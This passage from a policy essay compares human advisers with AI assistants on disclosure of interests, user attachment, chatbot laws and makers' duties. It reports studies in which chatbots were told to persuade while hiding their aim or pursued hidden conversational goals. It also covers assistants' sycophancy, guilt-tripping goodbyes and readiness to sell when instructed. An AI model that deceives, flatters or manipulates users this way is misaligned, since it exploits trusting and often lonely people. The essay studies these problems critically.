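| *Larger prizes, including a $50 voucher* | |
| Conflict, client not told | 30% |
| Adviser told the client | 75% |
| *Different sources of the warning* | |
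| Adviser told the client | 77% |
| A note told the client, and the adviser knew | 60% |
| A note told the client, and the adviser didn't know | 43% |
| *Client chose after the adviser had left* | |
| Conflict, client not told | 12% |
| Adviser told the client | 42% |

After a disclosure, the clients trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They could see all the prizes and still rated lottery A as more attractive, so they weren't confused. They said they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down and pressured to help. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the client takes "I earn money if you choose B" as a request, like a beggar's. The clients were also less pleased with their choice afterwards and liked the adviser slightly less, so they weren't simply being generous.

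When clients could reconsider after the adviser had gone, the share choosing the worse lottery, B, fell from 71% to 41%. Many clients were still doing a favour for a stranger they would never see again. Disclosing seemed to make advisers feel better. In the first experiment, 62% of the disclosing advisers whose clients chose B then took lottery A for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had not disclosed.

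### Whether fondness makes refusal harder

A client who likes her adviser has two reasons to feel more of this pressure. She cares more about whether he gets his commission and about what he thinks of her. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) studied the second reason in *Insinuation Anxiety*. Once an adviser has disclosed a conflict of interest, refusing his advice can look like accusing him of dishonesty. They suggest that a shopper would feel little of this anxiety with a used-car salesman, whom nobody expects to be selfless, but might feel a good deal with a close friend who was selling a car.

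The idea fits salons well. If a stylist of fifteen years mentions that she gets a commission on the expensive conditioner, her client has to choose between a bottle she doesn't want and an awkward six weeks before her next appointment. (A stranger could just put it back on the shelf.)

None of these experiments tested whether fondness increases the pressure. The lottery players were strangers, and the pairs in the house-price experiment stayed together but communicated only through written reports. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a study in which dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentists. That is consistent with fondness adding pressure, but the study wasn't about disclosure, and the patients may have had good reason to trust their dentists. The same paper cites an opposing view that a breach of trust stands out more in a new relationship. So fondness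 could also protect an adviser from suspicion, or make the client angrier if she feels betrayed, as Marit Anti's customers did.

The effect on strangers isn't entirely consistent either. In three online experiments, people imagined a doctor who admitted a personal interest, financial in two of the experiments, in the treatment he recommended. His admission made people trust him less and worry more about seeming to accuse him, but it made them no more likely to follow his advice, and sometimes less likely. In the fourth experiment, a trained actor offered 253 ferry passengers either $5 in cash or a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average, and recommended the ticket. When he said nothing about his own interest, 20% took the ticket, compared with 42% when he mentioned his small bonus. Nearly all the increase came from women, 15% of whom took the ticket without the disclosure and 47% with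 it. People probably find it easier to refuse an imagined doctor than a man standing in front of them.

Much of this pressure should be missing with an AI assistant. The user decides alone, the assistant doesn't earn the commission, and a "sponsored" label resembles the note that warned clients without involving the adviser. The lottery experiments therefore suggest that disclosure would work better with an assistant than in a salon. This is less likely if the assistant says in its usual friendly voice that its maker earns a fee, since some users seem to worry about an assistant's feelings.

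### When disclosure has helped

Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers faced penalties, or when they dealt repeatedly with the same client and reputation mattered. Clients also do better when they can easily get a second opinion, because the conflicted adviser's opinion then stands out. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, applied the coin-jar idea to advisers who had a reputation to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

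Disclosing that there is no conflict helps too. In one of the doctor scenarios, patients trusted a doctor more after he said he had nothing to gain. This might encourage advisers to give up their conflicts so that they can tell clients they have none. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is a disclosure of this kind, though it doesn't cover the company's interest in selling subscriptions.

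Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the experiments that favour disclosure, arguing that it works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers are usually biased without knowing it, and a client who sees no sign of dishonesty has little reason to discount their advice.

### Telling users that it is a machine

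Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of telling people that they are talking to an AI. In the study, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue for two to six turns with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side with facts and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it.

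The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 or 99% said so afterwards. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one.

This experiment measured political persuasion in one short chat, so it can't show what a reminder does to someone who has confided in ChatGPT for a year. But attached users seem to know just as well that they are talking to a chatbot. The interviewees in *Digital Companionship* formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to a chatbot, but they still grew sadder about the prospect of losing it as the month went on.

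Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them or gossip, and confiding brings them closer to it. A reminder may therefore strengthen the bond that lawmakers want it to weaken. It may also upset people who already feel sad that their companion isn't a person, and the researchers worry that in extreme cases it could worsen suicidal thoughts. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional.

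Their argument rests on earlier studies, not on a trial of reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), they urged researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. University of British Columbia researchers are more hopeful, saying in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that reminders within a chat could help and that some users don't know chatbots aren't real. Both groups could be right about different people. A child who thinks a chatbot is alive would learn something from a reminder, while a lonely widower who knows what ChatGPT is would not.

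### Telling users what it is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. This group rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted the campaign penalized more heavily.

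So information about purpose can protect people where information about identity doesn't. But the chatbot still moved people by 6 points after they had read its instructions. The notice was also far blunter than anything a company would write voluntarily, since it revealed an intention to deceive. Cain and Banker complain about unrealistically clear cases like this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could mislead people about its purpose unless somebody checks.

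A "sponsored" label beside an answer shows that someone has paid, but not what the assistant's maker earns or whether the payment affected the answer. Research on bloggers gives some idea of how people might react. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) therefore argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

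The blogger's mistake seems possible with assistants too. Someone who sees that a bank has sponsored a suggestion may conclude that the bank is a serious one. People usually ask an assistant a question so they can get on with something else, and they may not think carefully about a small grey label. But readers expect a blogger to have her own opinions, while ChatGPT's ads are in separate boxes and look like ads. The blogger result applies more directly to a sponsored recommendation inside the answer, which OpenAI says it doesn't allow.

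*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) looked at what happens when people learn about a chatbot's design. The researchers built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults talked to it for a month, about 75 hours in all. Day had a hidden goal for each conversation. Sometimes it pressed for more about a person's feelings, and sometimes it claimed to be bored and changed the subject. At the end, the researchers showed participants the goals, the instructions and the profile Day had built of them.

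Some participants felt more in control after the reveal, while others felt disenchanted. Yun and colleagues suggest letting users look up this information when they want it, so that people who prefer not to think about it don't have to. But the users who most need to know would probably be the least likely to look. Because the reveal came after the month was over, the study doesn't show whether people who knew from the start would have grown less attached. With 22 participants, it is also too small to show how common either reaction is.

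The salon research has no good parallel to a notice that a company has turned up an assistant's warmth. A client who learned that her stylist had a script for asking about holidays might be hurt, but she could still believe that the stylist had come to care. A user who reads the notice doesn't have that consolation, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that she may keep coming back anyway.

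### What the laws require

Most AI laws concentrate on disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, which users already know. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The rule covers general assistants as well as companion apps, but given what people said in the experiment, the exception could apply to most of them.

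The table compares the main rules. The Chinese row describes the December 2025 draft, which shows the regulator's approach more reliably than companies' exact duties.

| Rule | Notice | What else it demands | General assistants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with an AI, once, unless obvious | Labels for deepfakes and marking of AI-generated content | Yes |
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, a reminder and a suggested break every three hours | A published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; limits on sexual material for minors | Probably some, depending on how people use them |
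| New York, Article 47 of the General Business Law (in force since November 2025) | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Mostly not |
| China, draft on humanlike AI services | That it is an AI, with pop-ups at login or on signs of dependence, and a prompt to pause after two hours | An easy way to leave; no designing for dependence; a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companions | Only as far as they offer emotional interaction |

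Whether a disclosure law covers an AI assistant depends largely on the law's definitions. California defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, and it excludes products that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT can sustain something like a relationship, and many people don't use it only for work, so OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that it falls wholly outside the law. New York's definition requires a system designed to simulate a continuing human relationship, and it exempts products mainly designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. A company that sells its assistant as a tool has a much better case for exemption there, even if some users form relationships with it.

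The three-hour interval also suits a single long session better than a daily habit. Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every evening. She would spend more than 240 hours a year with it but never get California's reminder, because no conversation lasts three hours. New York's notice at the start of a conversation would reach her, if its law covered the product. China's draft comes closest to addressing the problem, because it ties some of its reminders to signs of dependence. But to detect those signs, a company would have to analyse intimate conversations even more closely.

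New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law, while California lets people who suffer harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A private right to sue may matter more for attached users, who can describe harm that regulators haven't noticed.

Few of these rules deal with the company's commercial interest, but Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots does. It requires suppliers to label ads and name the ads' sponsors, and it bars them from using what someone says in a session to choose ads for other products. The law applies only to chatbots that offer something resembling therapy, or that a reasonable person would think could provide it. If it covered ordinary assistants, it would rule out much of the way ChatGPT selects ads. The EU requires political advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people. Those rules don't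 cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a model for rules that would.

None of the laws in the table requires a company to tell users that it has made a product warm or built it to prolong conversations, though some restrict such designs. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, and a lonely user of a friendly assistant would find it hard to prove either manipulation or significant harm. China's draft is more direct and forbids companies to make replacing people's social lives a design goal.

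American states are quickly adding chatbot rules. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, with laws passed in 16 of those states by the end of July. Most of these measures target emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. Virginia's legislature did not pass its own two bills and sent them to the commission for study.

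JCOTS concluded that it makes no sense for policy to separate companion apps from assistants people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying models and from features such as flattery and prolonging conversations. It cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. A law limited to companion apps would miss many of these people if most of them use general-purpose products, as Kirk and colleagues' survey found in Britain. The commission recommends design rules that cover all users, and reporting requirements so that outsiders can find out what works.

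Many states have instead focused on minors, and ten of the new laws include provisions for them. This is partly because a White House order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety laws. A rule about how an assistant treats a lonely adult is therefore the kind most likely to meet federal opposition.

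## What assistants and their makers owe attached users

Long before AI assistants existed, some clients came to harm after growing attached to therapists, financial advisers and paid carers. Professional bodies and legislatures responded with rules that go beyond disclosure. Disclosure alone adds little for a client who is fond of her therapist, because she already knows that he is a therapist and that he charges by the hour.

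### Rules for people whose clients grow attached

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) limits multiple relationships, in which a psychologist also has another role in a client's life, such as employer. Psychologists must avoid a second relationship if they could reasonably expect it to impair their judgement or effectiveness, or to expose the client to exploitation or harm. The code permits harmless ones, so a psychologist in a small town can buy bread from a client. If a harmful relationship develops anyway, the psychologist must take reasonable steps to resolve it in the client's interests. The code also forbids sex with current clients, and with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends.

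Disclosure wouldn't help much here. Suppose a psychologist rents a flat to a client. The client knows he is her landlord, but she may still hesitate to complain about the boiler to someone who has heard about the worst week of her life. He may also go easy on her in therapy because she pays the rent on time.

Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice that suits the client's objectives. Loyalty means that the adviser can't put his interests ahead of the client's. He must eliminate any conflict of interest, including one that biases him unconsciously, or explain it well enough for the client to accept or refuse it.

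The SEC expects advisers to explain their conflicts of interest more fully than a small grey label could. They can't write that they "may" have a conflict when they already have one. Even a client's informed consent doesn't release them from giving advice in the client's best interest. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, they must remove it or reduce it until they can explain it. These rules address the problem in the Boston audit, where many clients couldn't tell good advice from bad. But the duty still lets advisers earn a living. The SEC's draft said that they must put the client's interest first, and after an industry group objected, the final version said only that they must not put their own interest ahead of the client's.

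California's rule on paid carers goes furthest in discounting the client's apparent wishes. In 1993, newspapers reported that a California lawyer was drafting estate plans for elderly clients that left large gifts to himself and his colleagues. The legislature created a presumption against such gifts and extended it to carers in 1997. Under *Probate Code section 21380*, a court presumes fraud or undue influence if a dependent adult leaves something to a carer in a document signed while the carer was working for her, or within 90 days before or after. The carer can keep the gift only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that there was no fraud or undue influence. A carer who fails has to pay the costs of the case.

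The California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008), a review of an earlier version of the law, gives three reasons for this suspicion. The carer spends long periods alone with the client. The client relies on her for necessities and may be ill or confused. A large gift to an employee, unlike one to a daughter, is unusual enough to need explaining.

An old California ruling describes undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". This fits the lottery players in the disclosure experiments, who could see that one lottery was better but chose the other because refusing the adviser felt awkward. Similarly, a carer who told her client every morning that she hoped for an inheritance would not make the client any freer to disappoint her.

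The law was harder to apply when carers were also friends. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California refused to exempt carers who had been friends with the client before they began providing care. The Commission thought the law should exempt unpaid friends, and cited a woman who had left a large gift to a friend of 30 years who looked after her as a volunteer. Unpaid carers with a personal tie to the client are now exempt. But the law firm Severson & Werson describes a ruling that free room and board counts as pay. By that standard, a free chatbot whose maker sells advertising wouldn't count as an unpaid friend.

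The presumption also applies to people who commit little of the abuse. In a 1998 study that the Commission cites, relatives were responsible for over 85% of confirmed financial abuse of elderly people, and in-home service providers for 1.7%. Most old people have relatives and few have paid carers, so these shares don't show which group is more dangerous. California exempts close relatives mainly because people normally leave money to their families. *The Uneasy Case for California's "Care Custodian" Statute* (2013), a critique of the earlier law, reports that no other state barred gifts to carers.

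Businesses also try to keep staff and customers from getting too close, but they do it to protect themselves, whereas psychologists do it for the client's sake. Newman, Lings and Gudergan, in *Tensions in Business Relationships*, list methods such as rotating staff and giving each customer several contacts. They also propose that employees torn between friendship and business can give the business role more weight in their own minds, which they call professional distancing. In their account, distance stops an employee from favouring a friend over the firm, but they offer no data.

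### Why hairdressers have no such rules

Many places license hairdressers, but the licences cover hygiene and skill. Nobody forbids a hairdresser to go to a client's wedding or lend her money. The stakes are usually small, since a friendly stylist ordinarily does nothing worse than sell an expensive conditioner. The client can judge the haircut herself, and she can go elsewhere if she minds the embarrassment. Some clients are as vulnerable as people in therapy, like the woman in North East England who talked to her stylist about her husband's decline, but that stylist had little to gain beyond the next appointment.

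No single occupation's rules would fully suit an AI assistant, because its role changes with how people use it. When it helps with a spreadsheet, it needs no more rules than a hairdresser does. It resembles a financial adviser when a user asks about her pension, and a therapist when she can't sleep after a funeral. If she stops making decisions without it, it begins to resemble a carer.

Some firms are registered with the SEC as both brokers, who sell investments, and advisers. When they do both jobs for the same client, they have to tell the client which role they are acting in. An assistant's duties could similarly depend on what the user is asking it to do. This would be harder to arrange than in finance, because a conversation can move from a mortgage to a divorce within a minute, with no formal step to mark the change.

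Another approach would be to give some users more protection than others. The Commission objected to the old California law because it treated everyone with a disability as vulnerable, whether an 80-year-old with early dementia or a 20-year-old with a spinal injury. The Commission recommended asking whether the particular person could manage her affairs and resist pressure. A special rule for lonely users would have the same fault, and many of them would find it insulting. But judging each user individually means watching her conversations closely, so rules that apply to everyone are better where they burden ordinary users little.

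### How warm an assistant should be

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is the main reason to think that makers owe users some restraint in warmth. Attachment peaked at a fairly mild level of warmth, which typical commercial models were already approaching, and extra warmth brought no detectable gain in wellbeing. Training models to be warm has also made them less accurate. A maker that makes its assistant warmer because people come back more often therefore benefits without clearly helping its users.

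But the trial found no detectable harm to wellbeing from warmth either, and in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a caring chatbot relieved loneliness much more than a formal one. A widower who wakes at three in the morning probably wants something better than a polite list of helplines. The evidence doesn't support making assistants brusque. It supports courtesy and some kindness, roughly the personable behaviour that Njoku's salon clients valued. It doesn't show exactly how warm an assistant should be, since it comes mostly from one model and British adults.

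Many people would say that the setting is none of the maker's business. Adults choose sentimental friends, chatty hairdressers and long-running soap operas without having to prove that these do them good. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, describes an assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and aims to maximise users' autonomy. A company that decides a user's affection is bad for her, and makes the assistant less warm without asking, is treating her like a child. *Digital Companionship* adds that people already face stigma for their relationships with chatbots, and Replika users in earlier research often hesitated to mention theirs. An assistant that treated affection as a symptom could make this worse.

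The main reply is socioaffective alignment, an idea that Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the trial, proposed with other co-authors in a separate 2025 paper. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want. Socioaffective alignment concerns how the system behaves in a relationship with its user, where "preferences and perceptions evolve through mutual influence", in a passage quoted by Muldoon and Parke. If using the assistant changes what the user wants, giving her what she wants doesn't show that the assistant is good for her. Kirk and her co-authors would start from people's basic psychological needs and try to protect their autonomy, human relationships and long-term wellbeing.

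The trial gives this argument some support. A month with a warm version left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, so if a user asks for a warm assistant in the fifth week, her request is partly a result of the first four. Some participants also missed the AI more while liking it less, so it is hard to say they got what they wanted.

But human friends change what people want too, and a woman who takes up sailing because of her husband still enjoys it. The proposal also needs someone to judge a user's long-term wellbeing, and if the maker does this, the result is paternalism from a company with something to sell.

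California's law on gifts to carers suggests a way to protect dependent people while respecting their choices. A dependent client can leave money to her carer without triggering the presumption of undue influence if an independent lawyer discusses the gift with her and certifies that she is making it freely. Similarly, an assistant could start out moderately warm and let the user turn the warmth up or down, with a plain description of what the setting does. The maker should not then turn it up for her, whether deliberately or by training on ratings, because an adult's right to choose a warm assistant doesn't entitle the company to make that choice.

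Some people will turn up the assistant's warmth and regret it. A user could also decide in advance whether she wants the assistant to mention it if she starts using it every night, much as people ask a friend to stop them from texting an ex. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the people who need it most may not bother to set it up.

### Goodbyes, advertisements and unwelcome answers

A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving would require the least sacrifice from makers. Assistants rarely use emotional pressure at a goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues found that it makes people more inclined to quit a companion app. The rule needs an exception for users who have asked for a clingy character in a story. An assistant should also try to keep someone talking if her goodbye sounds like a suicide note.

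Restricting advertising costs more. The SEC requires advisers to remove or reduce a conflict of interest they can't properly explain, and that rule fits intimate conversations well, because a woman describing her divorce is in no state to consider how an advertising auction works. OpenAI already keeps ads away from conversations about subjects such as mental health, but the trust a user develops in those conversations could still help sell her products in later ones.

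California's law includes a 90-day window to cover this kind of delay, since a carer's influence isn't limited to her shifts. The equivalent for an assistant would be to keep what a user says in an intimate conversation out of ad selection permanently, and perhaps to show her no ads at all for a while afterwards. Someone who confided every week would then never see an ad. In August 2026, OpenAI was earning about a dollar a year from ads per weekly user, so it could afford this for a minority of its free users. As that figure rises, the objection to withholding ads gets stronger, because ads pay for free access, and people who can't afford a therapist often can't afford a subscription either.

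Candour is the hardest duty to fulfil because users like agreement. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted a sycophantic AI more, so a candid assistant may lose users to a flattering one. A candid assistant would also need to be most careful with sad users, since warm models made more errors than ordinary ones, and the gap was wider when users said they were sad.

There are also good objections to constant candour. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want to be heard, and an assistant that immediately takes the sister's side would be unkind and possibly wrong, since it has heard only one account. But the assistant can comfort her without blaming the sister, by saying that the argument sounds horrible and that it knows only one side.

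The harder case is a user who says, "just be on my side". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an assistant's tone can shift with the conversation, but the assistant should abandon truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. This sensibly stops an assistant from sliding into agreement because the user seems to want it, but leaves open whether a plea for loyalty counts as an instruction. The SEC's account of an adviser's duty is useful here, because the adviser has to adopt the client's goals, not her opinions. If a user wants to be on speaking terms with her sister by Christmas, agreeing with everything she says would serve her poorly.

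### Making room for other people

The findings on loneliness, from the Chicago diner to the users of Character.AI, suggest that an assistant should help users keep up with other people. OpenAI has accepted a version of this duty. In October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to recognise "emotional reliance", which it defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The model now encourages such users to contact people offline and seek professional help. According to Search Engine Journal, the company reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standard. These are relative reductions, based on its own tests and clinicians' reviews. The figures measure what the model writes, not whether users then contact anyone.

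The advice can also be tactless, as when a chatbot recommends friends to someone whose friends have died. A person who gets the same suggestion every evening will learn to stop mentioning that she is lonely. A stylist who knew her client well would suggest something specific, such as a choir that was looking for altos. An assistant could do something similar by offering to draft a message to the user's sister or find out when the bowling league meets. A user who isn't interested can ignore the offer. The company could lose some conversations, which is a reason to measure whether the offers work over months and not only whether the replies look right.

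The case for firmer guidance is clearest for teenagers, since the argument that adults should be free to choose doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'.

### Retiring a model that people are fond of

Psychologists' ethics code has separate standards for interrupting and terminating therapy. Before ending treatment, a psychologist should normally prepare the client and suggest other therapists where appropriate.

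OpenAI did nothing like this when it first removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Wu recounts that its launch demonstration for GPT-5 had the old model write its own eulogy. That November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that they hoped GPT-4o would die soon because it was insufficiently aligned, and later deleted the post. A salon owner who joked about a departing stylist in front of the stylist's regulars would expect to lose some of those customers.

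OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It gave about two weeks' notice before the final retirement in February 2026. Software developers could use an older version of the model for nearly a year longer. Companies generally give developers extra time because sudden changes break the developers' products. Wu cites research on programming interfaces that recommends marking a feature as obsolete before removing it, warning people early and telling them what to use instead.

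Ordinary users could get the same treatment, with perhaps three months' notice, a fixed date, and an easy way to download their conversations. Naming a replacement is harder. Wu argues that users may not see a newer version as a replacement for the old one. A recommendation wouldn't have helped much for someone who had named her assistant Rui, but she could at least have had time to say goodbye. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, few people felt worse after a farewell unless they had used the coldest version.

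Long notice has drawbacks. Separation distress in the trial rose most in the final week, so a longer countdown might spread the sadness over months. An old model also takes up hardware that could serve many more users of a new one. When a model is unsafe, the notice should be shorter, but the maker can still explain its reasons. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update within days, just as psychologists have to stop a therapy that is harming the client.

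These obligations don't require a company to run a model forever. A client can reasonably expect her stylist to tell her before leaving, but not to stay. The company can keep the model instead of deleting it, which is what the GPT-4o campaigners were asking for by the summer of 2026. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Preservation makes a return possible, and it costs little because nobody has access to the model in the meantime. For the same reason, it would console only some of the people who are grieving.

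### What the makers have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic calls the one for Claude a constitution. The table compares the six duties with the companies' published rules and related commitments.

| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate warmth | Warmth that suits the context; users can adjust the tone | Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend who cares about the user is |
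| No guilt when a user leaves | Answers optimised for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" | No encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| No selling in intimate conversation | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics | No ads in Claude |
| Candour | No sycophancy; truthfulness unless the user explicitly asks for something else | Honesty even when it is unwelcome |
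| Support for other relationships | Encourages offline contact and professional help when a user seems too reliant | Emotional support that also shows concern for the user's other sources of support |
| Notice when a model retires | About two weeks for GPT-4o in 2026 | Keeps the weights of released models |

Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app mostly list harmful outputs to prevent, such as dangerous instructions and sexually explicit material. They contain far fewer commitments that an attached user could hold the company to.

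The two longer documents already contain, on paper, most of the duties that the salon research suggests. The last row is the weakest, because a company can write a eulogy or store a copy of the weights without promising notice. OpenAI's phrase about time on site also lets the company decide which time is beneficial, so it could count a lonely user's third hour of the evening as beneficial or not.

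OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its rules because it tries to write the rules up to three months ahead of what the models do, training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and no training covers every situation. In March 2026 it released test scenarios that cover as many of the rules as possible, and it reports broad improvement from one model to the next. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, makes a similar admission about attachment, describing current behaviour as a mixture of deliberate design and side effects, some of them unintended.

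Outsiders can check for themselves whether models follow their makers' published rules, as *SpecEval* (2025) does. In its main analysis, the same model writes and judges the answers, so a failure means the model judged that its own answer broke its maker's rules. Failures are therefore hard to dispute, but passes are less convincing, because a model may overlook the same faults when judging as when writing. Flattery is a likely example, since a model that tends to be agreeable may also rate agreeable answers as acceptable.

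Tests of single answers also can't show whether a company is keeping some of these promises. OpenAI says its rules describe the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The model doesn't control which ads appear or when it is retired. OpenAI's commitment not to use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. A company that builds a shopping assistant on the same model hasn't made that promise, and the experiment with sponsored flights showed that most models will readily sell when told to.

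### A legal duty of loyalty

Companies can rewrite their own rules, as OpenAI did several times with its advertising policy in 2026, so some legal scholars would rather make loyalty a legal duty. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies which collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The case looks stronger for assistants than for the social networks and search engines Balkin had in mind, because users ask assistants for advice and follow it.

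Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such a company's directors already owe a fiduciary duty to its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, the directors would be promising loyalty to two groups with opposing interests. This objection is weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions, since its users are also its customers, but it grows stronger as the company sells more ads.

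A loyalty duty modelled on financial advice would also have a loophole. The SEC lets clients consent to a conflict implicitly, by continuing with an adviser who has disclosed it. For an attached user, continued use is the behaviour at issue. Someone who dreads losing her assistant will accept almost any notice above the chat window, and the company could then say that she had agreed.

California's approach to carers avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the person who gains. Under the same rule, a company that used intimate conversations to sell things to a user would have to show that it hadn't exploited her. This seems fairer, because the company has the records and the user has little evidence beyond her feelings. The rule would work best for specific acts such as a sale, because nobody could say which of a thousand friendly replies had amounted to undue influence.

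A broad duty of loyalty might also backfire. If a company could be sued whenever an attached user came to harm, its lawyers would want the assistant to be as distant as possible, and lonely users would lose a source of comfort without gaining another. That is a reason to limit legal duties to conduct a court can recognise, such as guilt-tripping users who are leaving, using what they confided to choose ads, or withdrawing a model without warning when there is no safety reason to hurry. Warmth and candour are matters of degree, so published standards that outsiders can test would probably do less damage than leaving those qualities to judges.
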